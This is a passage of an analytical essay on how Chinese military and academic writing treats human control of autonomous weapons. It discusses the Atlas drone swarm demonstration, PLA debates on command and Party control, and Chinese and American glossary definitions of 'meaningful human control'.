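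The review applies the label of human-machine fusion in decision-making so broadly that it doesn't indicate whether a person must approve a shot. Its eight military examples, all from American or British developers, include some systems that mainly gather and display information. They also include Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, which, according to the review, automatically detects, tracks and destroys aircraft, missiles and ships, and also supports commanders' decisions.

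The term 人机协同 does not settle who decides. In *迈向人机共生时代* ("Towards an era of human-machine symbiosis"), the Chinese psychologists Zhu Ao, Liu Huashuo and colleagues (2025) list the distribution of decision-making power (决策权力分配) as an open problem in collaborative decisions, alongside emotion, trust and moral alignment. They worry that a machine may have too much power or too little.

A defender of the term could reply that a sensible division of tasks will keep people in control anyway, because people are best at judgment. Zhao and Lü's article partly supports this reply. In their scheme, software assesses threats, drafts plans and reassigns tasks during the fight, and may take over most of the repetitive calculation that needs a quick reaction. The commander concentrates on high-level decisions and "confirming key events" (关键事件确认). The foreign system they admire alerts the commander when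 the mission reaches a key decision point and waits for confirmation.

But Zhao and Lü give the commander these tasks because people handle them better and because handing over the rest reduces the load. On that reasoning, a task should move to the machine once the machine does it better. A right to decide doesn't depend on who performs better, since an officer keeps the authority to order a ceasefire even when a computer becomes better at predicting casualties. Zhao and Lü also don't say whether opening fire is always a "key event". If it is, their commander is in the loop for each attack. If only the start of the mission counts, the drones may do all the firing on their own.

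### Command at the top, less control at the bottom

Chinese authors divide the work between people and machines largely according to the level of war. The strategic level covers whether to fight, for what purpose and when to stop. The tactical level covers particular engagements, such as which drone attacks which vehicle.

The main survey of the question is CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), which covers 52 articles published between 18 October 2017, the day of Xi's speech to the Party Congress, and 1 December 2020. It found that most authors expect people to keep command of autonomous systems, especially in strategic decisions, but to have only limited control over them in tactical decisions. A minority expected machines to replace people completely as war becomes too fast and complex. Human-machine teaming, one of the most prominent themes, appeared in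 34 of the articles.

The articles divide tasks between humans and machines in very different ways. One author wants commanders at all levels to decide personally when to begin an operation, and calls total machine autonomy a disaster for humanity. Two others would have people deploy the forces, handle targeting, assign missions and define success, after which the weapons would reconnoitre, strike and assess the damage on their own. Another expects people to shape AI weapons through software, data and goals. All of these authors could say that humans remain in command, and most could call the arrangement collaboration.

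The finding is useful but less certain than its frequent repetition might suggest. *PLA Daily* published 69 per cent of the articles, and all of them came from outlets tied to the Party, the government or the PLA. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that these are not research publications and that the articles may not reflect the technology the PLA is building. The 34 articles are those that discuss teaming, and the survey does not say how many make up the "most" who favour limited tactical control. Its summary is also less qualified than its detailed chapter, which reports little consensus on the level at which people should control weapons directly. The footnote for the strictest position, control through the whole cycle from observation to action, cites an essay on overseas Chinese, evidently by mistake, so a reader cannot check who held that position.

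The survey is also old. Bresnick's later reading of Chinese journals covered obstacles to military AI and did not sort authors by level of command, so the newer evidence on this point consists mostly of single articles, which differ. In Zhao and Lü's 2023 article, the commander sits in a crewed vehicle inside the formation and confirms events during the fight, which is more tactical control than the survey's summary suggests. The autonomous swarm that Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng recommended in October 2026 gives people less tactical control. The amount of control seems to depend on whether a person is close to the fighting and responsible for only a few machines.

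Tasks can also be divided by level under the American directive, so "humans remain in command" can be true of an attack even if nobody approved the individual shots.

### One operator and 96 drones

On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television showed what it called the first full-process demonstration of Atlas (阿特拉斯), a drone swarm system. The Chinese original is CCTV Military's *首次全流程展示！国产无人机蜂群作战系统震撼亮相* (2026) ("First full-process display of a Chinese drone swarm system"). CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), an English version for foreign broadcasters, gives nearly the same account. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. The launch vehicle carries the logo of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group and holds 48 fixed-wing drones, which can carry cameras, jammers or explosives.

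The testers set up three similar-looking targets on a range, one of which represented an enemy command vehicle. Atlas had to find and hit that one. CCTV's account does not fully describe the steps that matter most for human control.

| Step | Who performed it, according to CCTV |
|---|---|
| Choosing the types of drone and their launch order | Not stated; probably people |
| Scouting the three targets | The system |
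| Picking out the command vehicle | The system, "autonomously" |
| Deciding to attack it | Not stated |
| Ordering the launch | Not stated |
| Opening the launcher and spacing the drones | The launch vehicle |
| Keeping formation and avoiding collisions | Software, with the drones sharing information |
| Locking on to the target and hitting it | The drone |
| Supervising the attack, with power to stop it | Not stated |

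The footage shows an operator at work, but neither version says what the operator was doing. Zhang Wei, an engineer on the project, says that the swarm has identified the vehicle and adds, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." His "we" may mean that somebody gave an order between identification and launch, or he may just be speaking as an engineer presenting his team's machine.

In Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that a single operator directed up to 96 drones in the demonstration, but the Chinese report presents 96, which is the load of two launch vehicles, as a capacity. It says that only one "technician" (技术人员) is needed to control that many drones. It doesn't say that one person did so during the filmed strike, and Zhang's commentary follows a single drone towards the target.

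If one operator did have to make a decision for every drone, the time would be very short:

- Within two minutes, 120 seconds ÷ 96 drones leaves 1.25 seconds each.
- Within three minutes, it leaves about 1.9 seconds.
- Within five minutes, it leaves about 3.1 seconds.

These averages assume that the operator never pauses, looks at a map or answers the radio. The problem is clearer when requests form a queue. A launch vehicle releases one drone every three seconds, so two vehicles working in parallel would have all 96 in the air after 141 seconds. If each drone sent a request for a decision after the same length of flight, requests would arrive two at a time, every three seconds. An operator who spent ten seconds on each would have answered 14 by the time the last pair arrived, leaving 82 unanswered. Answering all 96 would take 16 minutes, and the last answer would come nearly 14 minutes after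 the request.

The operator could manage if the system required fewer decisions. Some of the drones would be scouts or jammers, and if only 24 were armed, five minutes would allow 12.5 seconds for each. If the drones attacked in eight groups of twelve, with one approval per group, the operator would have 37.5 seconds for each group. If all 96 were going to the same target, the operator could spend the whole five minutes on a single decision. Whether the operator has meaningful time therefore depends on what one approval covers, and neither version of the report mentions that.

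CCTV Military compares the operator of 96 drones to a person holding nearly a hundred kites on one line. The image is meant to convey ease and firm control. But a person holding one line can let out or pull in all the kites together, and can't steer one away from a house. One person's control over 96 drones may well be limited in the same way.

For now, Atlas is probably an example of what *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation. RUSI thinks this term describes current technology better than "swarm", which it reserves for drones that are collectively intelligent and react to new situations by themselves. Atlas's drones reportedly share information and correct their positions, but the test, as CCTV described it, included no unexpected events. It was also an easy test of recognition,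 because a blind guess among three targets would succeed one time in three. One filmed hit is therefore weak evidence of how often the software would pick the right vehicle among lorries and buses.

The Tsinghua glossary separates *target identification*, working out what an object is, from *target confirmation*, checking that it is a lawful target, and assigns both to the AI system. *Operation authorization* gives the system authority to act within a defined scope under human supervision, and *decision confirmation* is a review of the machine's decision for legality and risk. CCTV's reports document identification but don't show who or what confirmed that the target was lawful, who authorised the strike, or whether anyone reviewed the decision before the drone hit.

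The footage is consistent with all the main arrangements. A commander in the command vehicle may have approved the target before launch, in which case the drone behaved much like a fire-and-forget missile. The operator may have watched, ready to abort the attack. Or somebody may have authorised the system at the start to attack any vehicle that matched a stored description. Neither report says whether the drone could still have been called off after locking on, or what it would have done if it had lost its link. Mako found little public information on legal vetting in the early design of Chinese AI targeting systems, so outsiders can't infer the answer from the design process either.

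## Which human is in control: human primacy and Party command

Chinese state television did not report who authorised the Atlas swarm to attack, and the Chinese terms do not specify which human is in control either. 人 can mean one person or people in general, so "Humans remain in command" is true whether the human is a technician at a console, a general 200 kilometres away or the engineer who wrote the targeting software a year earlier.

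Mao Zedong argued that people, not weapons, decide wars, and PLA authors still draw on his claim when they explain why machines can't replace commanders. The PLA answers to the Communist Party alone, so the leadership has its own reason to worry about a weapon that acts without orders.

### People, not weapons

Mao made the claim in 1938, in his lectures *On Protracted War*. Japan had better aircraft, guns and ships and had already captured Nanjing, and some Chinese concluded that their country could not win. Mao replied that weapons matter but people decide the outcome (决定的因素是人不是物), because people have to wield military and economic power and because morale counts. He was arguing that China should keep fighting. He did not discuss who should approve a shot, since a soldier fired every rifle.

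*PLA Daily* repeated the claim almost word for word on 30 March 2023, in an article on people's war, the Party's doctrine of fighting with the support of a mobilised population. The sentence appears in a passage on relying on the masses, where the decisive people are the population as a whole, not drone operators in particular.

Jia Yushu (2020), in *现代化战争中的人和装备* ("People and equipment in modern war"), asked which people the formula refers to. Jia, who studies the philosophy of technology at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, considered several groups. He argued that operators were decisive in the age of swords, but that mechanization made them less so and intelligentization will eliminate them first. Developers put more and more knowledge into weapons but do not fight. Owners can raise armies and start wars, but both sides have owners, so the result again depends on the equipment.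 He concluded that the "people" in the formula do not correspond to any actual group.

Jia illustrates this with Guan Yu, a general famous in legend for a great blade that nobody else could handle. He wrote that Guan Yu would give up the blade if offered a machine gun, which is the product of far more people's work. By this reasoning, the people who conceive and design weapons have replaced the soldiers who use them as the decisive humans, and the equipment itself is becoming the soldier.

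Jia is a civilian who mocks the orthodox formula, so his essay is poor evidence of PLA doctrine. But some military authors share the premise his argument depends on, that building the machine counts as taking part in the fighting. The May 2021 *PLA Daily* article that called decisions based on commanders' experience alone "dull and slow" also described sensing, deciding and striking by algorithm as "the ultimate contest of human intelligence" (人类智能的终极对决). On that premise, a fully autonomous weapon is compatible with everything Mao claimed.

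In March 2021 *PLA Daily* printed a debate on whether uncrewed systems would take the leading role in future wars. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf 2022) summarises the debate. One side, under the name Liang, expected uncrewed systems to do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. The other, under the name Hong, replied that people always control the equipment and that more intelligent weapons need more high-level commanders. Hong also argued on ethical grounds that people must control the "right to fire", because American drones had killed many civilians and because fighting from a distance lowers the threshold for war and weakens moral restraint.

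Hong's points about equipment support human direction of the war, in which people would design the systems, start the fighting and command operations. Xiao Xingfu's 2022 article, which CNA summarised, describes a similar role. None of this requires a person to act at the moment of attack. The right to fire comes closest to requiring approval of each strike, but a commander can also grant that right for a whole area or night. The American example also fits Hong's argument poorly, because those drones had remote crews and people approved the strikes that killed the civilians.

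*PLA Daily* more often argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and the blame of war. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for statements that give commanders the final decision over AI-enabled operations, or responsibility for it. Lim found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so these statements became only slightly more common relative to coverage of AI in command. The count also depends on keywords, and "human-in-the-loop" was one of the phrases that could qualify an article.

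This argument supports naming a commander for every operation but not requiring approval of every strike, since a ship's captain is responsible even for a collision that happens while he is asleep.

In other PLA writing, people have a smaller role even before the attack. On 11 February 2020, *PLA Daily* contrasted informatized war, with "people in the loop", with intelligentized war, with "data in the loop" (数据在回路中). The article proposed that people should go from leading (以人为主) to only assisting (以人为辅) in data cleaning, information searches and pattern recognition. The proposal is modest and concerns reconnaissance, but pattern recognition determines which lorries are shown to the commander as launchers.

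*PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a PLA debate about AI and officers sharing command decisions. The 2020 Japanese version also says that people would withdraw from the front line but keep strategy and campaign command. In that role, they could direct a war without seeing any of its targets.

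### Why a disobedient machine is a political problem

The Party calls its authority over the PLA "absolute leadership" (绝对领导). Mao stated this principle in 1938 when he said that the Party commands the gun and the gun must never command the Party. Party committees sit inside PLA units, political officers share authority with commanders, and the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, has final authority. An officer who moves troops without orders threatens this arrangement, even if the move saves lives.

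Suppose a drone hunting for launchers mistakes a coastguard's radar lorry for one and destroys it, killing the crew, while the leadership is negotiating a ceasefire. The deaths would be a moral problem for any army. In the PLA, the drone would also have used force that nobody in the Party's chain of command decided on, and might have ruined the leadership's chance of a ceasefire. The drone could not have been educated by a political officer beforehand or be punished by a court afterwards.

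Metcalf's 2022 review centres on what he saw as a conflict between the PLA's desire for the benefits of autonomy and the Party's demand for absolute control. The operator of an autonomous weapon at some point relinquishes control to its software, which Metcalf judged unacceptable under the PLA doctrine of the time. He nevertheless expected the PLA to adopt such weapons once it was satisfied that it had solved the control problem, whatever Chinese officials had declared in public.

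His evidence was thin, as he acknowledged. He found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI and only a handful of PLA sources with some authority. General works on military ethics are openly political. Their authors place ethics under the Party's guidance and hold up selfless soldiers such as Lei Feng as examples. The writing on AI reads quite differently:

- Wu and Qiao warned in *PLA Daily* in April 2020 that responsibility for a faulty smart weapon would spread among designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors.
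- Specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked in 2019 who would answer for a weapon that destroyed a civilian target by mistake. They also worried about a superintelligence that might enslave humanity.
- Zhang and Yang, of the National University of Defense Technology, concluded in 2021 that the best weapon system for now combines people and machines, since it keeps the safety and stability of human judgment. Every work they cited was foreign.

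The last detail fits Metcalf's observation that PLA researchers often raise a concern by summarising Western scholars who share it, because recommending policy is the Party's prerogative.

None of Metcalf's sources on AI ethics discusses the Party's role. He suggests that the authors may have taken it for granted, which is plausible but makes his thesis hard to test, since it would fit both sources that discuss the Party's role and sources that don't. He largely infers the link between Party control and autonomous weapons from how the PLA treats ethics in general. The pattern is similar in Lim's much larger collection, where arguments about commanders and battlefields outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. Lim warns against making too much of the ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA, and an argument made in operational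 language can still serve a political purpose.

The Party has a more prominent place in Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), *China and the Ethics of Military AI*. They mapped the domestic Chinese debate from official, military and academic sources, and describe their article as the first systematic attempt to do so. They identify three principles:

- Ethical standards depend on national sovereignty and are not universal.
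- Human control has primacy, and the Party leads it.
- Ambiguity is a strategy for balancing international cooperation against national security.

A position paper that China submitted to the CCW in 2021, which Metcalf quotes, illustrates the first principle and perhaps the third. In one sentence, China asked countries to uphold "the common values of humanity" and to observe "national or regional ethical norms", without specifying which should prevail when they conflict.

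"Party-led human control" identifies which human is in control more directly than the newspaper's references to commanders. But Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson use the phrase to describe a debate, and what people argue can't show how a PLA unit sets up its weapons. They also stress that Chinese participants do not reject ethics and actively debate how to govern military AI.

The wish for Party control can also be a reason to rely on AI. Lim reports that by August 2026 Xi had lost five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, including Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members with substantial operational experience. Bresnick and two colleagues had argued in March that the leadership does not fully trust its chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support for that idea in *PLA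 Daily*. It still makes some sense, because software has no patron or faction, and a leader whose main fear is disloyalty could come to trust a predictable machine more than a talented general.

### "Human primacy" in the ministry's own words

On 11 March 2026, Defense Ministry spokesman Senior Colonel Jiang Bin answered a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI. The questioner also mentioned American operations against Venezuela and Iran. The ministry published his answer in both languages as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026).

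The English version reads "human primacy must be upheld in military applications of AI", and the Chinese reads 人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导. 由人 means "by people" and 主导 means to lead or play the dominant part, so a plainer translation would be "people should lead the military use of AI". MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) uses "human-led" in its summary but "human control" in its headline.

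主导 (leading) does not require doing every task oneself, so the term fits both a general who directs a campaign and an operator who approves a strike. Jiang came closer to addressing individual attacks when he criticised letting algorithms hold the power of life and death over people (让算法掌控人的生杀大权). He also objected to AI influencing decisions about war "excessively" (过度), which implies that some influence is acceptable. He made both remarks in an answer about American conduct and named no Chinese weapon or rule to which they would apply.

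The English text contains a further commitment, that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text has no such clause, and neither does Wu Ming's (2026) *Global Times* report, *国防部:反对用AI优势谋求绝对军事霸权*. This difference doesn't show that China has one policy for foreigners and another for readers at home, because the ministry had used the wording in Chinese in November 2023, and China's UN paper, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, contains a similar phrase. A translator may have added a familiar formula. Still, anyone who quotes the English as a new Chinese commitment should know that the corresponding Chinese sentence is weaker.

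The UN paper also states that human beings (人类) bear final responsibility. The word distinguishes people from machines but doesn't identify a particular person.

### An order the operator doubts

A headquarters orders a drone strike on a lorry that its intelligence officers have identified as a missile launcher. The order names the target, cites the source and estimates civilian harm at an acceptable level. Forty minutes later the operator sees people passing bundles up to the back of the lorry. They could be soldiers loading camouflage nets, or a family leaving home. The software still classifies the vehicle as a launcher and can finish the attack without the operator.

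The order looked lawful when headquarters issued it, but the duty of precaution still applies. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so someone has to notice the doubt and have the power to act on it.

A defender of the Chinese tradition can begin with Mao's view that weapons do not decide wars. The army has taught this for decades, so it has grounds to resist an engineer who insists that the software's judgement is best. The commander is personally responsible, and so has good reason to listen when the operator reports the bundles. The Party fears unauthorised force, so it has a motive to demand a way of pausing the attack, even if nobody in the headquarters cares about the family. During a pause, the drone can keep circling while the operator's report goes up the chain.

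Youngjune Chung also argues that Party-led routines teach the armed forces self-restraint and compliance with rules, and reduce information gaps where people and machines interact. Some of Metcalf's material is consistent with this view. One Chinese book on military ethics, for example, is meant to develop soldiers' "ethical self-awareness" and lists knowledge of the law of war among the questions that the armed forces must settle.

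But headquarters gave the order, so a drone that carries it out is doing what the chain of command decided, and the operator is the one who might depart from it. A drone programmed to hold fire whenever it detected people with bundles would also be acting outside its orders, and the principle of absolute leadership gives no reason to prefer unauthorised restraint to unauthorised violence.

The ethics training that Metcalf describes could make the operator's position worse. If right conduct comes from the Party's guidance, an instructor may treat the operator's doubt as a personal defect and never check the lorry again. Chung's "rule compliance" is open to the same objection, since obeying a superior is also a rule.

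Fear of reporting bad news adds to the danger. Lim cites disciplinary rules from late 2025 against faking readiness for war or inventing training results, and argues that the purges encourage officers to tell their superiors what they want to hear. An officer under that pressure is unlikely to pass on a technician's suspicion that headquarters has chosen the wrong lorry. Lim expects false reporting to damage AI systems that depend on human reports much more than systems that work from sensors. In this example, the drone's camera may be reliable while the target list behind the order is not, and the drone would have no way to check the list.

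For this operator, the argument that the tradition protects obedience is stronger. PLA authors and Party doctrine offer well-developed reasons to stop a machine that exceeds its orders, but little support for a person who wants to stop a machine that is following orders. This problem also exists outside China. Most armies expect soldiers to obey unless an order is plainly unlawful, and the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the American directive do not give the operator a veto either.

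Hong's "right to fire" would protect the operator's judgment if it included a right to refuse, but Hong discusses only control over firing. None of the PLA authors discussed here explains whether an operator who reports a doubt to a superior may hold fire while waiting for an answer, how quickly the superior must answer, or what the drone should do in the meantime.

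## How Chinese writing renders "meaningful human control"

CNAS used "*meaningful* human control" to mean something close to an operator who can see people loading bundles onto a lorry and has the authority to wait. Chinese scholars freely use a standard translation of the phrase, 有意义的人类控制. In their papers for the Geneva talks, Chinese officials have either criticised the phrase or not used it. Some Western commentators nevertheless write as if it were the Chinese government's own term.

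### What 有意义 suggests

有意义的人类控制 is a word-for-word translation of "meaningful human control". 有意义 means "having meaning", 人类 means "humankind" or "human beings", and 控制 means "control". Lawyers and diplomats writing in English use "meaningful" to distinguish the real thing from a token, as in "meaningful consultation". In everyday Chinese, 有意义 more often means "worthwhile", as in a 有意义的 summer spent teaching village children. A reader who doesn't know the English phrase could therefore take the Chinese one to mean control that is worth having, and would get little idea of how much control is enough.

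Translators could instead have chosen 实质性 ("substantive"), 切实 ("real and practical") or 有效 ("effective"). Any of these would make it clearer that only pressing a button doesn't count as control, but they also narrow the idea. An engineer could claim that a stop switch that works every time provides 有效的人类控制 ("effective human control"), without asking whether the operator understood what was on the screen.

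Translating "human" as 人类 rather than 人工 also avoids suggesting that a person operates the weapon by hand. 人工控制 is the ordinary engineering term for manual control, as opposed to automatic control.

The translation does not explain Chinese doubts about the concept. Specialists treat the Chinese phrase as a label for the English one, and states that were not relying on the Chinese wording also called the idea vague and unhelpful in Geneva in 2015.

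### A route through Paul Scharre's book

The first use of "meaningful human control" in Chinese is hard to establish. United Nations translators probably needed a Chinese version soon after the CCW began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, because Chinese is an official UN language.

One later route is clearer. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) reviewed *Army of None*, by Paul Scharre, co-author of the CNAS primer, in *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will change future war"), and both worked on the book's Chinese translation. Zhu directed a military strategy institute at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, where Long was a master's student.

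The reviewers identify the central question of Scharre's book as whether people should cede life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines. Their verb for "cede", 让渡, normally describes the transfer of rights or property, so it makes the question one of authority, which 人机协同 (human-machine collaboration) leaves open. They add that Scharre's standpoint and views have limits, but recommend the book as a useful reference. The review fits a habit Metcalf noticed among PLA researchers, who raise concerns through Western scholars.

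Long wrote about the subject again in 2020, in an article with Xu Nengwu on arms control for lethal autonomous weapons. Its title refers to "dilemmas, ways out and a strategy for participation" (困境、出路和参与策略), which presents the topic as a problem for negotiators. Zhu later joined the group that wrote the Tsinghua glossary. He knew Scharre's work well, so the Chinese definition probably doesn't differ from the American one out of ignorance.

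### The Tsinghua glossary of 2024

CISS lists fourteen members of the working group behind its glossary, seven of whom worked at the centre. Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, who teaches intelligent systems, were professors at the National University of Defense Technology. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling were retired senior colonels who had worked at the PLA's National Defense University. Li Qiang directed a military law institute, and the other two members taught at Tongji and Peking universities. Such a group knows the PLA's vocabulary well but cannot bind the PLA. It called its definitions "interim findings", and the American experts likewise warn in the Brookings glossary that official policy will supersede their definitions.

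The Chinese glossary has 26 entries on weapons, platforms, technologies, command and the relationship between people and machines. The group borrowed where it could from the PLA's 2011 dictionary, national technical standards or China's working paper for the CCW. It marked the headings that had no exact Chinese equivalent. For "chain of command", it gives "command relationship" as the nearest Chinese term. Its entry for "decision point" describes a commander who receives an order, works out what the superior intends, assesses the situation and decides what the troops will do. The American entry describes a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision.

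The group wrote that "meaningful human control" is "not an official military term" and that scholars had developed the concept in their papers. It cited no source for its definition, which begins "Our understanding is".

Readers could easily infer too much from that disclaimer. If "official" means listed in the PLA's dictionary, the phrase's absence from the 2011 edition shows very little, because Article 36 began its campaign only in 2013. The phrase isn't official in the United States either, where the Pentagon's directive refers to "human judgment" and the American experts had to take their definition from the CNAS primer. But the members from PLA institutions would probably have known if the armed forces had adopted the term by 2024. Their account of the phrase's origin makes it sound more like a theory than a demand, because it leaves out Article 36's campaign.

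In the group's definition, people confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points in the mission, such as target verification, targeting and the moment before a strike. The weapon must not rely only on the predictions or judgments of its sensors or software.

Read plainly, this is a strict standard that amounts to a human in the loop with several checkpoints. Yan Ke and colleagues' commander, who can step in but need not approve anything, would not meet it, and neither would Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng's autonomous swarm. The group could be strict because it was defining a term that it said the PLA does not officially use.

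Its entries on the "chain of decision" are more permissive. They assign *target confirmation* to the AI system itself. *Operation authorization* must come with clear rules, purposes and restrictions, but it covers a whole scope of action. "Processes and mechanisms" carry out *decision confirmation*, and the entry does not require them to include a person.

If people must confirm at "target verification" while the AI system performs "target confirmation", they may be checking the system's work, or the two entries may conflict. The authorization entry fits a weapon with a human on the loop, because the system can act within the authorized scope without further approval. A second program could carry out the decision review.

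The entry on *task termination* has a similar gap. Its examples of reasons to stop are that the system has achieved its objective, has run out of resources, has met an insurmountable obstacle or has a task that is now pointless. They do not include an operator's doubt about whether the target is lawful. The list is open, so it does not exclude that doubt, but a programmer working from the entry would have no particular reason to let the operator stop the system because of it.

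A weapon could therefore complete the whole decision chain without meeting the group's own definition of meaningful human control. To meet it, designers would have to add a person at the checks that the chain assigns to the machine or to nobody.

### Moments of confirmation and conditions for judgment

The American experts define the same phrase by its conditions, using the three components from the CNAS primer.

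| Component in the American glossary | Nearest requirement in the Chinese entry | Missing from the Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Operators make informed, conscious decisions | People confirm at critical points | Any test of whether the person was informed or paying attention |
| Operators know enough to ensure that the action is lawful | The weapon does not rely exclusively on sensors or software | Any mention of law, or of what the person must know |
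| Engineers design and test the weapon for effective control, and operators are trained | None | Design, testing and training |

Other Chinese entries fill some of these gaps. The entry on decision confirmation covers legality, and the one on controllability includes human judgment in research and development. But the group did not make either a condition of *meaningful* control.

The American definition has its own gap, because it specifies no moment at which a person must act. The decision-chain section doesn't fill that gap. Its shared heading lists action authorization, decision confirmation, task termination and task reset, but under it the Americans placed four terms from US military doctrine, all about targets: development, acquisition, positive identification and validation. Validation includes a check against the law of war and the rules of engagement. These entries explain in some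 detail how staff examine a target, but not who authorises the machine to attack it.

Suppose the drone over the coast sends its operator three prompts: is this the target, is the aim point correct, and shall I strike? The operator is new and watching twenty drones. The picture shows a vehicle labelled "launcher" but cuts off the house behind it, and nobody has taught the operator how to widen the view. The operator presses "yes" three times in four seconds. A person has confirmed at each point the Chinese entry mentions, so on a literal reading of that entry the drone was under meaningful human control, even though this case fails every component of the American definition.

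The entry forbids strikes that rely exclusively on the machine's judgment. The Tsinghua group probably meant this to cover an operator who only repeats the label on the screen, as this one may have done. But the entry offers no way to tell a repeated label from a considered judgment. The log would show the same three confirmations if an experienced officer had studied the picture and reached the same answer.

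The opposite case is a loitering munition that homes on radar signals, roughly like Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s. Suppose a commander studies the intelligence file for an hour and establishes that the only radar transmitting in a stretch of empty desert belongs to an air-defence battery. Engineers have tested the munition against that type of radar, and its crew has trained with the weapon. The commander orders the launch, and forty minutes later the munition picks up the signal and dives. Nobody confirms the target between launch and strike. This probably satisfies the American definition, provided that the file was still accurate, but it doesn't satisfy the Chinese one unless the launch order counts as confirmation "before executing a strike".

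The American definition is more useful for detecting a careless or overloaded operator, and the Chinese one for detecting a change on the ground, such as a fuel convoy that parks beside the radar after launch. The Chinese definition is also easier to verify, because an inspector can count confirmations in a log but would struggle to measure how well an operator understood them.

The dialogue has since turned to larger risks. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides met in Munich in February 2025, proposed 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine. The nine terms the Americans published in March include loss of control, unintentional escalation and a military crisis set off by an AI-powered system. In January 2026 they added "dual-use technology" but left their definition of meaningful human control unchanged.

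### Human control as coalition politics

The two glossaries treat the disagreement as one about meaning, while an earlier Chinese-language study published by the Tsinghua centre explains it by national interests. In *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons"), Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023) drew on conference documents, 21 interviews with members of national delegations and notes from six visits to the expert group's meetings. They found that delegates had repeatedly debated the meaning of autonomy, automation and intelligence without reaching agreement. "Human control" gave them a new subject, and the term was vague enough for each side to interpret it in line with its own position.

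Two coalitions formed around "meaningful human control". The United States at first preferred "human judgment" and only gradually accepted "human control", as campaigners and developing countries pressed for a ban. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing voluntary "principles and good practices", which included human oversight from development to operation, compliance with humanitarian law and training for users.

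The other coalition began in June 2021 with six states, including Costa Rica and the Philippines, that were frustrated by the Non-Aligned Movement's slow progress. By December 2022 it had become the Group of 13. It wanted a binding treaty requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and explainable enough for people to control.

Zhu and colleagues offer three causes for the split, the first of which is military research. Rich states expect AI to give them faster, more precise strikes and to spare soldiers, who are expensive and may become scarce. States without such research fear falling further behind, and a treaty would hold the leaders back.

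The second factor is negotiating resources. Some poor states send a single delegate or an intern, and some send nobody to certain sessions. A delegation that small can hardly work out technical standards for the right degree of control, but it can support a ban, and campaigning organisations are willing to supply advisers.

The last cause is historical experience. The United States began testing nuclear weapons in the South Pacific in 1946, Britain in 1957 and France in 1966, and a Russian general said in 2017 that Russia had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria. The Palestinian delegation told the expert group it feared that rich states would develop autonomous weapons and test them on others.

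The account explains well why states that use the same words want different rules, but its evidence is weaker on the details. The two interviews that Zhu and colleagues cite individually took place in April 2017, four years before either coalition formed. Zhu and colleagues also report that the states with the fewest diplomats may be the least willing to join the debate at all, let alone press for a ban, which complicates the argument about resources.

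A larger gap is China, which belongs to neither coalition. Zhu and colleagues mention it mainly as one of several powers that have adopted soft ethical rules, citing its 2021 position paper on accountability and operator training. The causes they identify would pull China in both directions. It has the research base and diplomats of a great power, but it presents itself as a developing country and remembers being attacked with foreign weapons. These mixed interests would suit a government that endorses human control in general but avoids committing to a detailed version. This reading of China extends their argument and is not one of their findings.

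The paper uses 有意义的人类控制 ("meaningful human control") to describe the positions of both camps. It says that developed countries believe today's weapons are already under such control, while the Group of 13 wants laws to bring it about. The first claim attributes the phrase to the United States, which has avoided it. The paper also alternates between 适当 ("appropriate") and 适度 ("moderate") when it discusses what degree of human control is right, and a reader who sees 适度 could conclude that there can be too much human control.

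They doubt that any treaty will impose strict human control. They see the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a victory of moral politics over power politics, but a narrow one, since states may still use high-energy lasers against satellites. They also expect "hyperwar" (极速战), fighting too fast for humans to react, to weaken human control. Armies may rush unreliable systems into use, and machines may misidentify dams, power stations and hospitals that the great powers have not agreed to spare. Officers may also come to depend on the machine's advice, which is a serious problem for the Tsinghua definition because an officer who always follows that advice will still confirm every strike.

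By 2026, delegates in Geneva were debating the order of words. The chair's draft at the start of the year required "context-appropriate human judgment and control". He presented it to observers in a consultation described in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). At the session that opened on 31 August, he proposed "control and human judgment" instead. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Israel welcomed the change because the older order could lead readers to expect continuous human control while the weapon operates. Singapore objected to another proposal, under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation, noting that incoming missiles may leave an air-defence crew only seconds. Bangladesh, in effect replying to Israel and Singapore, asked that human involvement not become "merely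 remote or procedural".

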